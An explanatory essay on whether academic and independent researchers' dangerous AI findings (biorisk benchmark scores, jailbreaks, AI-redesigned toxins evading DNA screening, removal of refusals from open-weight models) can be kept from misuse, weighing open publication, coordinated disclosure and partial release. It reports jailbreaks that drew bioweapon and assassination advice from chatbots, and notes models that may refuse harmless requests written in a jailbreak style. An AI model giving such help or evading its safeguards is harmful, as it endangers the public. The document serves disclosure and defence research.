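# Can the publication of dangerous AI findings by academic and independent researchers be controlled?

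## What a dangerous capability finding is and who publishes them

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build large language models, programs that are trained on vast amounts of text and can answer questions, write code and, increasingly, carry out multi-step tasks. Before release, they train these models to refuse certain requests, such as help with weapons, and add filters that block dangerous questions and answers. Researchers outside the companies test how much harm the models could help with and how easily users can get around the refusals, and they publish much of what they find.

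A dangerous capability finding is a result showing that an AI system can help cause serious harm, or that its safeguards against doing so fail. The term covers both a table of virology test scores and text that makes a chatbot ignore its rules. A malicious reader could do very different things with the two, so the case for or against publishing a finding depends first on what it contains.

### Four kinds of content

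A published finding can contain a capability score, a demonstration that a system completed a harmful task, a method for defeating safeguards, and the data or code needed to repeat any of these. Many papers contain more than one.

A score records how well a model did on a fixed set of questions or tasks (a benchmark), and is usually published beside a score for human experts. SecureBio, a Boston non-profit that works on biological threats, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol around its limited release in June 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives a score of 68% on a test of rare biological knowledge, about nine points above the model's predecessor. The risk from publishing such a score is small because it doesn't reveal what to ask or what the model answered. But an attacker can still learn from it that a model is worth asking, and can use a ranking of models on laboratory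 troubleshooting to pick one.

Demonstrations go further. In the same round of tests, SecureBio asked a version of the model with its refusals removed to design genetic sequences that would evade the screening software used by companies that make DNA to order. On most attempts, the model found a known way past one commercial program. In its public summary, SecureBio reports this result and notes that the method would be inconvenient in practice, but does not describe the method. Even so, readers learn that such a search can succeed, and each detail added to an account like this brings it closer to a set of instructions.

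A method that defeats safeguards is useful to anyone who can copy it. The usual method is a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. A universal jailbreak works across a class of harmful requests. When a model runs on a company's own servers, the company can block a published method and make it useless, but companies do not always do so. The Spokesman-Review's *Why AI safety controls are not very effective*, a reprinted New York Times article from May 2026, describes a loophole in Anthropic's Claude that was still open weeks after the security firm LayerX reported it. Closing it might also have stopped companies from using Claude to test their own networks.

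No such repair is possible with an open-weight model. A model's weights, or parameters, are the billions of numbers, set during training, that determine its output. Developers of closed models keep the weights secret and sell the model's answers, while developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can download the model, run it privately and alter it. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one such release, with 501.3 billion parameters, that refuses or deflects 88.9% of harmful requests in the company's own tests. That figure applies to the model as released, but a person who has downloaded it can train the refusals away, and Reflection AI cannot recall the copy. Such retraining now takes very little effort, according to The Spokesman-Review.

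Publishing data and code carries two risks. Attack scripts, transcripts and answer keys let someone with less skill repeat what the researchers did. Publishing a question set can also ruin the test, because developers train new models on text from the internet, and a model that has seen the answers gets a meaningless score. SecureBio therefore plants identifying strings in its tests to detect leaks and keeps some tasks private. A working group on biological evaluations at the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) also rules out any exchange of benchmark content, evaluation data, source code or model weights within the group, although one of its tasks is to improve evaluation methods (NTI, 2026).

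A finding published only as a score may be safe to print but impossible for outsiders to judge. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) gives an example from Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic ran a trial of whether the model helped people plan to acquire a biological weapon, and set the danger threshold at five times the score of people who had only the internet. Those people scored 25%, which put the threshold at 125%, but the company did not state the range of the scale. Ho and Berg accept that some secrecy keeps dangerous details from spreading, but they doubt that it explains this kind of omission.

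### Who produces the findings

Five sorts of people and organisations produce most of this work outside the AI companies, and they answer to different masters.

| Producer | Who pays | Who employs | Who could say no |
|---|---|---|---|
| University groups | Research grants, foundations, sometimes a company partner | The university | The funder, the head of the laboratory, an ethics board where its rules apply |
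| Non-profit evaluators | Foundations, government contracts, fees from AI developers | The non-profit | Its management; the developer, if the test needs an unreleased model |
| Small security firms with academic founders | Clients, including AI developers, and investors | The firm, and often a university as well | The founders; a client, by contract |
| Competition entrants | A sponsor, through prizes | Nobody, or an unrelated employer | The organiser, through the contest rules |
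| Pseudonymous hobbyists | Nobody | Nobody connected with the work | The AI company, by closing an account; a platform, by deleting a post |

Funders have limited power to veto this research because some experiments are cheap enough to run without a grant. The Spokesman-Review reports that researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania spent less than $50 to push six AI models into a variety of harmful responses.

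The groups also overlap. Matt Fredrikson is a professor of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University and the chief executive of Gray Swan AI, a start-up that helps companies secure their AI systems. His university could in principle object to a paper, but it has no obvious say over what his company does. Gray Swan is also involved in competitions. Reflection AI's list of outside tests of its model includes a public Gray Swan bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for the flaws they find. Firms like Gray Swan are paid by the developers whose failures they uncover, so they have reason both to report a flaw privately and to advertise that they found it.

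Hobbyists have no clients, and some of them do not publish. Some jailbreaks spread widely online, but some people keep theirs secret so that companies will not fix the vulnerability before they have used it. The people a publication rule is meant to keep a finding from can therefore already have it, even if it was never published.

Non-profit evaluators depend most on permission, and SecureBio is a well-documented case. *SecureBio AI* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) lists the organisation's sources of income for 2025: a multi-year grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, several grants from an industry forum, licence fees from AI developers that use its tests, and contract work for the American government and the European Union. SecureBio says no payment depends on an assessment's result. Developers see its reports before publication and may mark confidential business information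 for removal, but they may not cut results to hide a model's performance.

Those are one organisation's rules. More widely, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers usually grant access to non-public systems through individually negotiated contracts whose terms outsiders rarely see, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessment. The access can be short, as when SecureBio had OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for eight days in April 2026. Most third-party assessments, however, use products that are already on sale, which requires little more than an account.

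### The Virology Capabilities Test

In April 2025 SecureBio and its partners published the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a benchmark of practical laboratory knowledge that has since become a standard reference in debates about AI and biological weapons. The partners were the Center for AI Safety, the MIT Media Lab and the Brazilian university UFABC, according to Chow's TIME report *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears*.

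Earlier tests had mostly covered textbook facts. Laboratory work often fails for reasons that no textbook gives, and a student learns to fix it by showing a colleague the cells and asking what went wrong. The VCT is modelled on that conversation, and SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes how it was made. The organisers recruited 68 virologists with at least a year of graduate-level research experience and an average of almost six. These experts wrote more than 500 questions from their own experience, each describing an experiment and asking for the fault or the next step. Other experts reviewed the questions without knowing who had written them, and the organisers removed any that a non-expert could answer by searching the web. That left 322 questions, 221 of them with an image.

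In the multiple-response format, each question lists several statements, and a response scores only if it picks every correct statement and no incorrect one. Four statements allow 16 combinations and ten allow 1,024, so guessing earns very little and even good scores look low. Virologists averaged 22.1% on questions chosen to match their specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test and beat 94% of the virologists on the questions they had answered. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6%, and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33.6%. Gemini 1.5 Pro, the first model to outscore the median virologist, came out in February 2024, fourteen months before anyone published the comparison.

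Even the people who produced the test disagree about how dangerous this makes the models. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), a commentary from the Center for AI Safety's side of the project, treats the score as a reasonable proxy for useful skill and concludes that public models raise biological risk by orders of magnitude. SecureBio is more careful and says that the test covers routine laboratory methods and does not measure hazard itself. The correct answer to each question is also the consensus of a few virologists, so a high score shows that a model is good at finding a consensus that individual specialists often miss.

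Ho and Berg consider the VCT much more informative than its rivals. They think a low score would have been good evidence that a model adds little risk, but a high score is ambiguous because making a weapon also takes manual skill and a laboratory. This reading fits the test's design best, since the test measures advice and nobody had to carry out that advice in a laboratory.

SecureBio mostly published the first kind of content: the method, the scores and a sample question, followed by a leaderboard and later a public dashboard of all its model scores. It withheld the full question set, and the question writers left out a small part of virology that SecureBio judged too hazardous to test at all. In an undated guide for contributors to a project of the same design, SecureBio wrote that the test would not be open access and that it might publish the test in part or share it on conditions. There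 is good reason to guard such a test, because its answer key is a collection of expert troubleshooting advice.

Scores have kept rising. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% and became the second model tested by SecureBio, after Gemini 3.1 Pro, to outscore every expert who had taken the test. GPT-5.6 Sol reached about 54% two months later. Open-weight models have also passed the expert average. On the 107 text-only questions of a revised edition, Reflection AI recorded 56.4% for the open model GLM-5.2 and 52% for its own Beam, compared with 21.1% for experts. This question set is different and smaller, so the results do not establish that GLM-5.2 is ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol, but they do show that a model that scores above the expert average in virology is available for download. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* concludes that even the best safeguards on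 closed models give little practical security while capable and permissive open models are freely available.

### From funding to readers

A finding can go through eight stages on its way to the public: funding, institutional review, model access, the experiment itself, the preprint, the conference, the code host and social media. Each is a possible point of control (also called a "chokepoint" in the literature), where some person or body could stop the finding. Few findings go through all eight, and a hobbyist may need only an experiment and a social media account.

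The VCT needed funding because its organisers paid experts for each question. According to SecureBio's guide for contributors, the money comes from donations and partnerships, and SecureBio offers $200 for each recruited specialist who supplies at least five usable questions. A funder could have stopped a project of this size by withholding money.

During institutional review, a university's ethics board examines a study to protect the people who take part in it, in this case the virologists who took the test. Neither SecureBio's account nor Chow's mentions an outside body that had to approve the release of the results.

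The organisers also did not need any developer's agreement, because they tested models already on the market. The experiment consisted of putting the questions to the models and marking the answers. Chow reports that the authors sent their results to the major AI companies months before publication. This is close to coordinated disclosure, in which researchers first warn the maker of a flawed system and publish after an agreed delay. xAI responded with a document in which it promised virology safeguards for later models, and OpenAI told TIME that it had added new protections against biological risks to the models it had just released.

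Researchers later began posting preprints, which are papers made public before peer review. Most preprints in this field go to arXiv, a free online archive that physicists started in 1991 and computer scientists now use heavily. Its moderators check that a submission belongs to its subject and has the form of a scholarly paper, but they do not peer-review it. Papers usually appear within days.

Formal review comes later. In machine learning it happens mainly at large annual conferences such as NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, which fill the role of journals in other fields. Authors submit by a fixed deadline, several anonymous reviewers grade the paper, and senior researchers decide some months later whether to accept it. Authors may generally post the same paper on arXiv in the meantime, so a rejection denies them prestige but leaves the paper public. Mueller and Donoughe report that SecureBio took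 several of its later benchmarks to NeurIPS.

Code hosts such as GitHub and Hugging Face store the programs, data sets and model weights that accompany a paper, and anyone can copy what researchers put there. The fourth kind of content normally becomes public on these sites. A question set that is closed to general access does not belong on an open host, so in this case SecureBio itself decided to withhold it.

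In the last stage, the result reached readers outside virology. SecureBio explained the test in its newsletter, TIME published an exclusive story, and notices circulated on online forums. In December 2025, Pannu (2025) cited the VCT in written testimony for a House Energy and Commerce Committee hearing on AI and biology. The European Commission has since hired a consortium that includes SecureBio to build the test into its assessments of AI models.

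## The case for open publication

Machine-learning researchers generally expect one another to publish, so that others can check and build on their results. Crootof (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms*, writes that the field's early leaders created this expectation deliberately. People who want researchers to publish dangerous capability findings on the same terms argue that nobody can keep such findings secret, because too many people can produce them, and that secrecy would do harm even if it were possible.

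Claims about whether secrecy is possible and whether it is harmful need different evidence. The first depends on how many people can produce a finding and how soon, and the second on who would use the knowledge and for what. Someone can accept one claim and reject the other. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI conceded that outsiders could rebuild its language model GPT-2, but withheld the model anyway.

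### What developers miss or keep quiet

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, make the fullest argument that withholding findings does harm. Most of the paper's 23 authors work at universities, and many test AI products. They list flaws that outsiders found in products already on sale, including many jailbreaks, weaknesses in image generators and gaps in the services that let customers adapt a model for their own use. They argue that a company's safety team is too small and too uniform to foresee what a worldwide public will do with a general-purpose system. Longpre (2024), in the talk *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, adds that testing before launch is not enough, because both the models and their uses keep changing after release.

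Developers also have a motive not to disclose what they do find. Longpre and colleagues report that in early 2024 no leading company published an evaluation of its safeguards that outsiders could reproduce. Brundage and colleagues add that public information about a system rarely reveals whether the developer softened or withheld negative results. Without independent findings, a government deciding whether to regulate a model, or a hospital deciding whether to buy it, can rely only on the developer's claims. Longpre and colleagues report that such findings have already informed the policy debate over whether open or closed models are safer.

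One of the co-authors, the artist Reid Southen, had published tests in which the image generator Midjourney appeared to plagiarise existing pictures. He told VentureBeat, for its report *Experts call for legal 'safe harbor'*, that Midjourney banned him three times, costing him nearly $300, and that the first ban came within eight hours of his posting results. Soon afterwards, he said, the company rewrote its terms to shift the blame for infringing images onto users. Copyright is far from biological weapons, but the conflict of interest is the same.

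Auditing could also remedy that conflict, without full publication. Brundage and colleagues, who also distrust companies that check their own work, accept that many details should stay confidential. They propose that auditors see the confidential material and publish their conclusions. This would give governments and buyers an independent judgement, although other researchers could not check it.

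### Who obeys a restriction

Rules against testing mainly deter people who intend to follow them. The terms of service of most large AI companies forbid users to jailbreak a model, and a company can close the account of anyone who does. This threat is more serious for a researcher, who may need the account for years of other work, than for a criminal, who loses little. Longpre and colleagues argue that honest testers therefore stay away from the weaknesses that malicious users are exploiting.

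They say this leads some testers to pick milder attacks than the ones that worry them, or to study text because harmful images would attract more attention. Others share a sensitive result only with close contacts, so it doesn't reach the public or most of the people who could build a defence. Much of the work at the time focused on Meta's Llama 2, which researchers could run on their own machines without risking the loss of an account. Crootof raises a related worry that closed publication favours large institutions over small ones and concentrates control of the technology.

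The evidence for this deterrent effect is thin. Longpre et al. drew it from informal discussions among themselves and their colleagues, and they acknowledge that the sample leaves out everyone who gave up or never started. They knew of account suspensions at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, but withheld most of the details to protect the researchers, and they describe OpenAI's enforcement as often lax. Company rules can also change quickly. OpenAI extended its legal protection for good-faith researchers to cover some work on model safety after reading an early draft of their paper.

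### Repairs, and flaws that nobody can repair

The security researcher Nicholas Carlini has spent his adult life finding flaws in computer systems, lately in machine-learning models. In *Why I attack* (Carlini, 2024), he answers a professor whose group's defences he had broken and who had accused him of not caring about improving security. He admits that he attacks systems mainly because he enjoys it, but he also considers the work necessary because "you can't fix something if you don't know it's broken".

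Carlini's decision on when to publish a flaw depends on whether anyone can fix it. If the system's owner can, he reports it privately and waits. When he and his colleagues found a way to make ChatGPT reveal parts of its training data, they gave OpenAI 90 days to fix it. When they worked out how to copy part of a commercial language model for a few hundred dollars, OpenAI changed its service before the paper came out. The owners of several image collections added checks before Carlini's group published a cheap way to plant malicious pictures in them. Longpre and colleagues also accept such a delay, usually of 90 days.

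These cases are good evidence that an outsider's report leads to repairs, but weaker evidence for publication itself, because each repair followed a private warning and came before the paper. A company may still act faster when it knows that a paper is coming. The Claude loophole that stayed open for weeks after LayerX reported it suggests that a private warning is not always enough. Carlini says he publishes after a repair because a flaw is often one example of a class. In an early project, he found that more than half of the browser extensions he examined were open to attack. Their developers could fix the faults he reported, but without publication other developers would have gone on making the same mistakes.

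Critics object that this habit of openness comes from computer security, where owners can usually repair the flaws that researchers expose. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, warn that AI researchers cannot assume disclosure will favour defenders in AI just because it often does in computer security. For example, nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release, so a published method for removing its safeguards works on every existing copy.

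Carlini draws the opposite conclusion from flaws of this kind. He argues that if nobody can repair a flaw, researchers should publish it immediately, because waiting for a repair is pointless. His example is Glaze, a tool that adds small distortions to an artist's pictures so that a model trained on them learns badly. The artist cannot update the protection on pictures that are already online, and anyone who has saved them can wait for a method that removes it. Delaying publication therefore leads more artists to rely on a broken defence. Carlini and his co-authors sent Glaze's makers a draft to check for errors, but did not wait for a new version of the tool.

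This answer is convincing for Glaze because the people at risk are its users, who can stop using it. It is less convincing for an open-weight model that could help someone make a weapon, because the possible victims may never have used the model and a warning gives them no way to protect themselves.

Carlini himself once kept quiet in a similar position. As a first-year student at Berkeley, he found a flaw in the enrolment system that would have let him remove other students from the university. Everyone who had built the system had left, so there was nobody to fix it. Students had to keep using the system, and the attack was easy to copy, so he said nothing in public for four years. He also accepts that a researcher should perhaps withhold an exploit if publishing it would get someone killed.

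The same reasoning supports publishing the fact that a safeguard on an open-weight model fails, because this can change what governments allow, what companies buy and what developers release next. It is a much weaker argument for publishing a working method.

### The withholding of GPT-2

One argument that secrecy is impossible is that if one researcher withholds a finding, another will soon discover it independently. Carlini reports that someone else independently discovered his model-copying attack and published it a week after he did. The best-known example involves a whole model rather than an attack.

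OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program trained on 8 million web pages to predict the next word of a text, on 14 February 2019. It had 1.5 billion parameters and could continue a short prompt for a page or more. OpenAI feared that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others and mass-produce spam, so it published a paper and a much smaller version but withheld the full model's weights, the training data and the training code. The company expected this to limit who could copy the work at first and to give the field time for discussion. It did not expect lasting secrecy, and wrote that nobody could control research of this kind "without slowing down the progress of AI as a whole".

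Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, describes academic language researchers' reaction to the decision as largely negative, with complaints that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI wanted publicity. According to Crootof, others suggested renaming the company "ClosedAI".

In June, less than four months after the announcement, Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich who had taught himself machine learning in his free time, said that he had rebuilt the model. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, Leahy (2019) estimates that he spent about 200 hours and €600–800 on the project. Google donated the expensive part, about a week on a machine that Leahy considered more powerful than OpenAI's. He had already released a model slightly larger than OpenAI's biggest public version at the time, and he promised to release the full-sized one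 on 1 July unless someone convinced him not to.

A week later Leahy announced that he would not release his model. By then he also knew that it was a poor copy of GPT-2. His *Addendum* (2019) compares the two models on three standard tests of text prediction, where lower scores are better. GPT-2 scored 18.67, 8.63 and 36.51, and his model scored 43.79, 109.47 and 202.29. Crootof therefore overstates what Leahy achieved when she writes that he replicated GPT-2. Leahy thought his model was no more dangerous than the small version of GPT-2 that OpenAI had released in February. He still withheld it, because it might have helped someone build a better one faster and because releasing it would have undercut his new view that researchers should respect one another's safety concerns.

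Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, succeeded where Leahy had failed, though they had no experience with language models. *OpenGPT-2* describes how they and their colleagues adapted the code of Grover, a similar model from another research group, and collected web pages by following OpenAI's published description. The computing would have cost about $50,000, but Google donated it. By their own measurements, their model predicted text about as well as GPT-2 on most of the data sets they tried.

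Gokaslan and Cohen recreated GPT-2 and published their weights after OpenAI released a half-sized version in August but before it released the full model in November. They argued that withholding the model offered little protection because so many others could recreate it, and that defenders needed large models to detect machine-written text. They also wanted to show that such work does not require an elite laboratory, as they explained in Analytics India Magazine's *OpenAI's Strategy Questioned As Grad Students Recreate The Infamous GPT-2*.

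Others had held back. In August, OpenAI said it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and that nobody had yet released a full-size model. The makers of Grover and the company Hugging Face had also adopted staged releases. Separate groups had thus shown considerable restraint for about six months, until one that disagreed made the others' restraint irrelevant. When OpenAI released the full model in November, it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far and acknowledged that motivated people could replicate language models without a release.

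The episode supports the claim that secrecy is impossible less strongly than it first appears to. OpenAI withheld a model but published the finding, including an outline of the method and evidence of what the model could do. Nobody learned how long the secret would have lasted if the company had published nothing.

Training a leading model has also become much more expensive. 3DTested's *Former Tesla AI Director reproduces GPT-2 in 24 hours for only $672* puts the cost of training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at more than $100 million. Two students with donated computing time could not rebuild such a model. A developer that keeps its weights secret therefore gains a lead of years, rather than the months OpenAI gained with GPT-2, but the lead is temporary because the cost of reproducing an old model falls steeply, as the article's title indicates.

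Producing findings about a model costs much less than building the model. Researchers at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania spent less than $50 to get harmful responses from six models. They needed access to the models but did not have to train any. The claim that nobody can keep a finding secret remains strong for tests like theirs. It is weaker for a study like the Virology Capabilities Test, which needed dozens of paid specialists, and for any test of an unreleased model.

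### Premises that still need evidence

In *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019) trace the dispute to different beliefs about how much harm misuse and reduced openness cause, whether limiting release prevents misuse in practice, and whether more dangerous systems are coming. The case for openness depends on the answer to each of these questions, and its supporters have offered only examples for several of them.

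One argument for open publication is that someone else may rediscover a withheld finding anyway. People remember Carlini's attack and GPT-2 because someone repeated the work, but a finding that one person kept quiet and nobody else made leaves no public record. Estimating how often and how quickly rediscovery happens would require counting those cases too.

Measuring how publication affects repairs also requires comparing flaws that researchers only reported privately with similar flaws that they also published or threatened to publish. Outsiders cannot easily show that they find flaws developers miss, because developers seldom disclose what their own testers knew. This matters less for the public, since a flaw the company concealed is as new to everyone else as one it missed.

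The case for open publication depends most on the premise that defenders gain more from the details than attackers do. GPT-2 is weak evidence for this because the main fears in 2019 were spam and false news, which do harm through volume and can be countered as they spread. A universal jailbreak for a model that outscores virologists could do harm even if only one reader misused it.

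## The case for voluntary restraint by researchers

Supporters of voluntary restraint accept that some readers will misuse some findings but still want researchers to publish. They would leave the decision about what to publish to the researcher, who knows what a finding contains before anyone else does. Even if no law requires it, a researcher can warn the affected company, wait for a repair, and report that a safeguard fails without explaining how to defeat it.

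The Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies, universities and campaign groups, developed the case for voluntary restraint after OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2. In its guide to publication decisions, it treats openness as a spectrum and advises researchers to publish most work as openly as possible. The aim of restraint is to make misuse harder, so that fewer people have the means to attempt it and others have time to prepare. The Partnership doesn't expect restraint to keep a dangerous result secret forever. The objection that others will eventually rediscover a withheld finding is therefore weak if defenders used the delay.

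In 2021 the Partnership on AI published a white paper with six recommendations. The Partnership asked researchers to discuss the possible consequences of their work in their papers, and research leaders to review those consequences earlier and commend staff who identify harmful ones. It asked conferences and journals to consider the consequences in peer review and set up a separate process for risky papers. The recommendations were voluntary, and most concerned foreseeing harm. Researchers who already have a working jailbreak need a procedure for handling it, such as the one used in computer security.

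### Coordinated disclosure, step by step

In coordinated disclosure, a researcher who finds a software flaw first repeats the attack to confirm that the flaw is real. The researcher then reports it privately to the software's maintainer, with enough detail for an engineer to reproduce it. The maintainer acknowledges the report and starts on a repair. They agree on a delay, often 90 days, during which the researcher says nothing in public. The researcher publishes when the repair is ready or the delay runs out.

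This arrangement gives the maintainer time to protect its users, and it lets the researcher see the flaw repaired and eventually publish. Without the deadline, the maintainer could postpone publication indefinitely and would have little reason to hurry. Many researchers therefore count the deadline from their first report, whether or not anyone answers it.

Coordinated disclosure suits an AI flaw when one company runs the affected model on its own servers, as OpenAI did when Carlini's group gave it 90 days to stop ChatGPT from revealing training data. It can also suit a finding about what a model can do, if that capability threatens one identifiable system. When an AI model found a structural weakness in HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, Anthropic coordinated the disclosure with HAWK's designers, according to deeplearning.ai's *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*.

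### Where AI findings break the sequence

Many capability findings expose a problem that no single party is responsible for fixing, so researchers have no obvious person to notify. The Partnership on AI gives the example of realistic fake video, which exploits human eyesight rather than a fault in someone's software. A researcher could warn people who work on detecting fakes, but anyone can claim to do that, and checking those claims takes time and invites accusations of gatekeeping. Looking for the right people can also reveal that the technique exists. The Virology Capabilities Test team could at least send its scores to the AI companies, but the companies could not strengthen the DNA suppliers or public health systems that a misused model would strain.

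Other flaws involve too many companies, because one jailbreak may work on models from several of them. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, run by developers, security organisations and public databases. Researchers had repeatedly asked the team where to report a flaw that affected several developers, and they often had to fill in several different forms. The shortest form had 7 fields and the longest 53. Only three of the systems accepted anonymous reports. Developers said they needed to know the model's version and how the user had accessed it, but most forms had a field for the model's name and none for these details. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors, so a researcher who tells one company may leave the others exposed.

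Longpre and colleagues have built a free reporting system, also called FLARE-AI, to fix this. The researcher first states whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it deliberately and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Such material can be illegal even to possess, and the system directs these cases to the proper authorities. Only six fields are compulsory. The researcher can then send one report to many developers, security agencies and databases, or download it and send it privately. Security researchers tried early versions on flaws they had already found, but the team has yet to measure whether the system brings in more reports or speeds up repairs, and it cannot make a recipient act.

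Language models are also harder to repair than ordinary software. A programmer can often fix a software bug by correcting the faulty lines, but a language model has no single line that makes a jailbreak work. Its developer can retrain it or add a filter, but either fix may block the reported prompt and not close variants of it. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) warn in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* that developers may tune their models against known test prompts without making them more robust in general. Some models may learn to recognise the style of a jailbreak and refuse harmless requests written in it.

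Developers of open-weight models cannot repair copies that others have already downloaded. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* cites the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, which, it turned out after release, could produce child sexual abuse material. Its distributors eventually withdrew the model, but it still circulates widely.

Carlini would publish a flaw immediately if it cannot be fixed. Supporters of restraint can instead leave out part of the finding, which protects people as long as nobody else works out that part.

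### Publishing part of a finding

In the most restrictive common form of partial publication, researchers release only aggregate scores, such as a model's average over a whole test, and outsiders cannot check them. A fuller paper also explains how the researchers ran the test and withholds only the prompts, data or code that would let someone repeat an attack.

Researchers can share the withheld material with people who request it and show a good reason. This lets others check the work, but the researchers have to judge strangers' credentials, possibly for years. With tiered access, an outside organisation can vet the applicants instead and restrict the most sensitive files to the fewest people.

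Researchers can also choose when to publish. The Partnership on AI describes two options. In staged release, researchers publish a weaker version first and watch how people use it. Alternatively, they can wait for a specific event, such as news that another group is close to the same result. This second option partly answers the argument that others will rediscover the finding anyway, because researchers can publish once withholding it no longer protects anyone. But they would have to know what their rivals were doing.

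Researchers who delay publication can lose credit for a discovery. To protect that credit, the Partnership suggests publishing a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the paper's file. The hash does not reveal the text, but when the paper appears, anyone can recompute it and confirm that the authors had written the paper by the time they published the hash. The Partnership also suggests that authors ask a conference to accept a paper but hold it back until a set date.

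Partial release requires someone to judge which parts are dangerous, and the Partnership doubts that researchers are always the right people to do it. They know the technology, but few have training in risk assessment. One failure it imagines is that an organisation publishes the parts it considers safe and a student reconstructs the rest. Gokaslan and Cohen had done much the same with OpenAI's description of GPT-2. The Partnership also warns that a company could use responsible publication as an excuse to protect trade secrets.

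### AI-designed toxins and DNA screening

The best example of restraint combined with repair is *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025). AI tools can redesign a known toxin so that its sequence looks less familiar, and the study tested whether DNA suppliers' screening software would still recognise it. The researchers found a flaw and worked with the companies that could fix it.

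Researchers used an open-source AI tool to generate more than 75,000 variants of known dangerous proteins and submitted them to four commercial screening systems, and thousands got through, according to heise online's *Study*. *The Paraphrase Project*, a page on co-author Eric Horvitz's website, describes how the team then worked with four DNA synthesis companies to develop patches. In a second trial, GlobalSpec reports, the patched tools caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences. The other 3% got through, though the variants were computer predictions and it is unclear how the resulting proteins would behave.

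The paper appeared in *Science* on 2 October 2025, after the team had deployed the patches. It reported the weakness and the size of the improvement, but the team did not openly release all of the underlying material. Researchers who want the rest must apply to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), which manages access. Outsiders can therefore still check the study, and the team does not have to vet each applicant itself.

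Several features made this case easier than most. The team's companion paper, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, calls DNA synthesis a key choke point because it turns a digital design into physical material. The flaw was in software that identifiable companies could update, and an update applies to every later order the software screens, whichever AI tool produced the design. The repair was incomplete, however, and SecureBio's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol still showed a gap in one commercial program the following June.

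### The disclosure rules of the MLCommons benchmark

MLCommons, an industry and research consortium that produces standard tests for AI, had a harder problem when it published its jailbreak benchmark in October 2026, because all eight models it tested were open-weight. The benchmark compares how often a model gives unsafe answers to plain harmful requests and to the same requests rewritten as jailbreaks. Across the eight models, the rate of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% for plain requests to 18.65% for jailbreaks.

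Maple and colleagues asked whether a detail documented a weakness or materially reduced the effort, skill or resources needed to exploit it. They treated every decision to publish as irreversible and judged each item by the worst harm it could realistically cause. They also considered whether would-be attackers mainly lack information or materials, since a published detail matters more if they mainly lack information.

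| Material | Public | Held for authorised reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Model results | An overall grade for each model and the drop in its safety under attack | Each model's results by type of harm and type of attack |
| Results by type of harm or attack | Figures pooled across all models | The individual records behind them |
| Attacks | Broad categories | The specific attacks, rewritten prompts and code |
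| Automated marking | The rules, stages and measured error rates | The models used, their instructions and their decision thresholds |

MLCommons took all its attacks from published papers, practitioners' reports and community submissions, so many of them are already public. Withholding the list cannot make those secret again, but it does stop readers from learning which attack works best on which model, and it makes it harder for developers to train their models to pass the test. JailbreakBench, a rival test, instead requires contributors to release their attacks so that others can reproduce the results.

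The danger of publishing only partly explains the gaps in the results. Maple and colleagues decided to publish results for a single model on a single type of harm only with margins of error, and their automated marker was not yet accurate enough to supply them. They expect to publish such results later for most types of harm. For weapons that could kill indiscriminately, they expect to publish only pooled figures, because such weapons could do catastrophic harm and specialist knowledge is one of the main barriers to making them. For child sexual exploitation, by contrast, specialists advised that figures for each model would help organisations that respond to abuse.

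This caution is a problem for readers when a result is hard to explain. Three of the eight models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. Maple and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including real robustness, a failure to understand the rewritten prompts and errors in the marking. Readers cannot tell which of these apply without the transcripts. MLCommons keeps the full records for auditors and trusted researchers, but the only completed outside check it mentions is a review of the attacks by one of its own member organisations. This kind of tiered access is much more convincing when the reviewers have no stake in the result.

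### Mindgard and Moonshot

The DNA study and the MLCommons benchmark had cooperative partners, but the British firm Mindgard did not when it reported a jailbreak to Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models. Mindgard sells security tests for AI systems, and its researchers work from Lancaster University.

In July 2026 Mindgard got two of Moonshot's models, Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm, to give advice on biological weapons and assassinations. It emailed Moonshot on 27 July and again a week later, then published its findings in a blog post on 12 September, 47 days after the first email. Mindgard says that Moonshot made contact only after the BBC asked it for comment in September. Moonshot then told the BBC that it welcomed outside scrutiny and was talking to Mindgard. It opened an internal review, but told Mindgard that its models had refused most such requests in its own tests. The dates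 come from bdnews24.com's *Chinese AI Kimi gives bioweapons advice after researchers crack its safety limits* (2026), which draws on the BBC's report.

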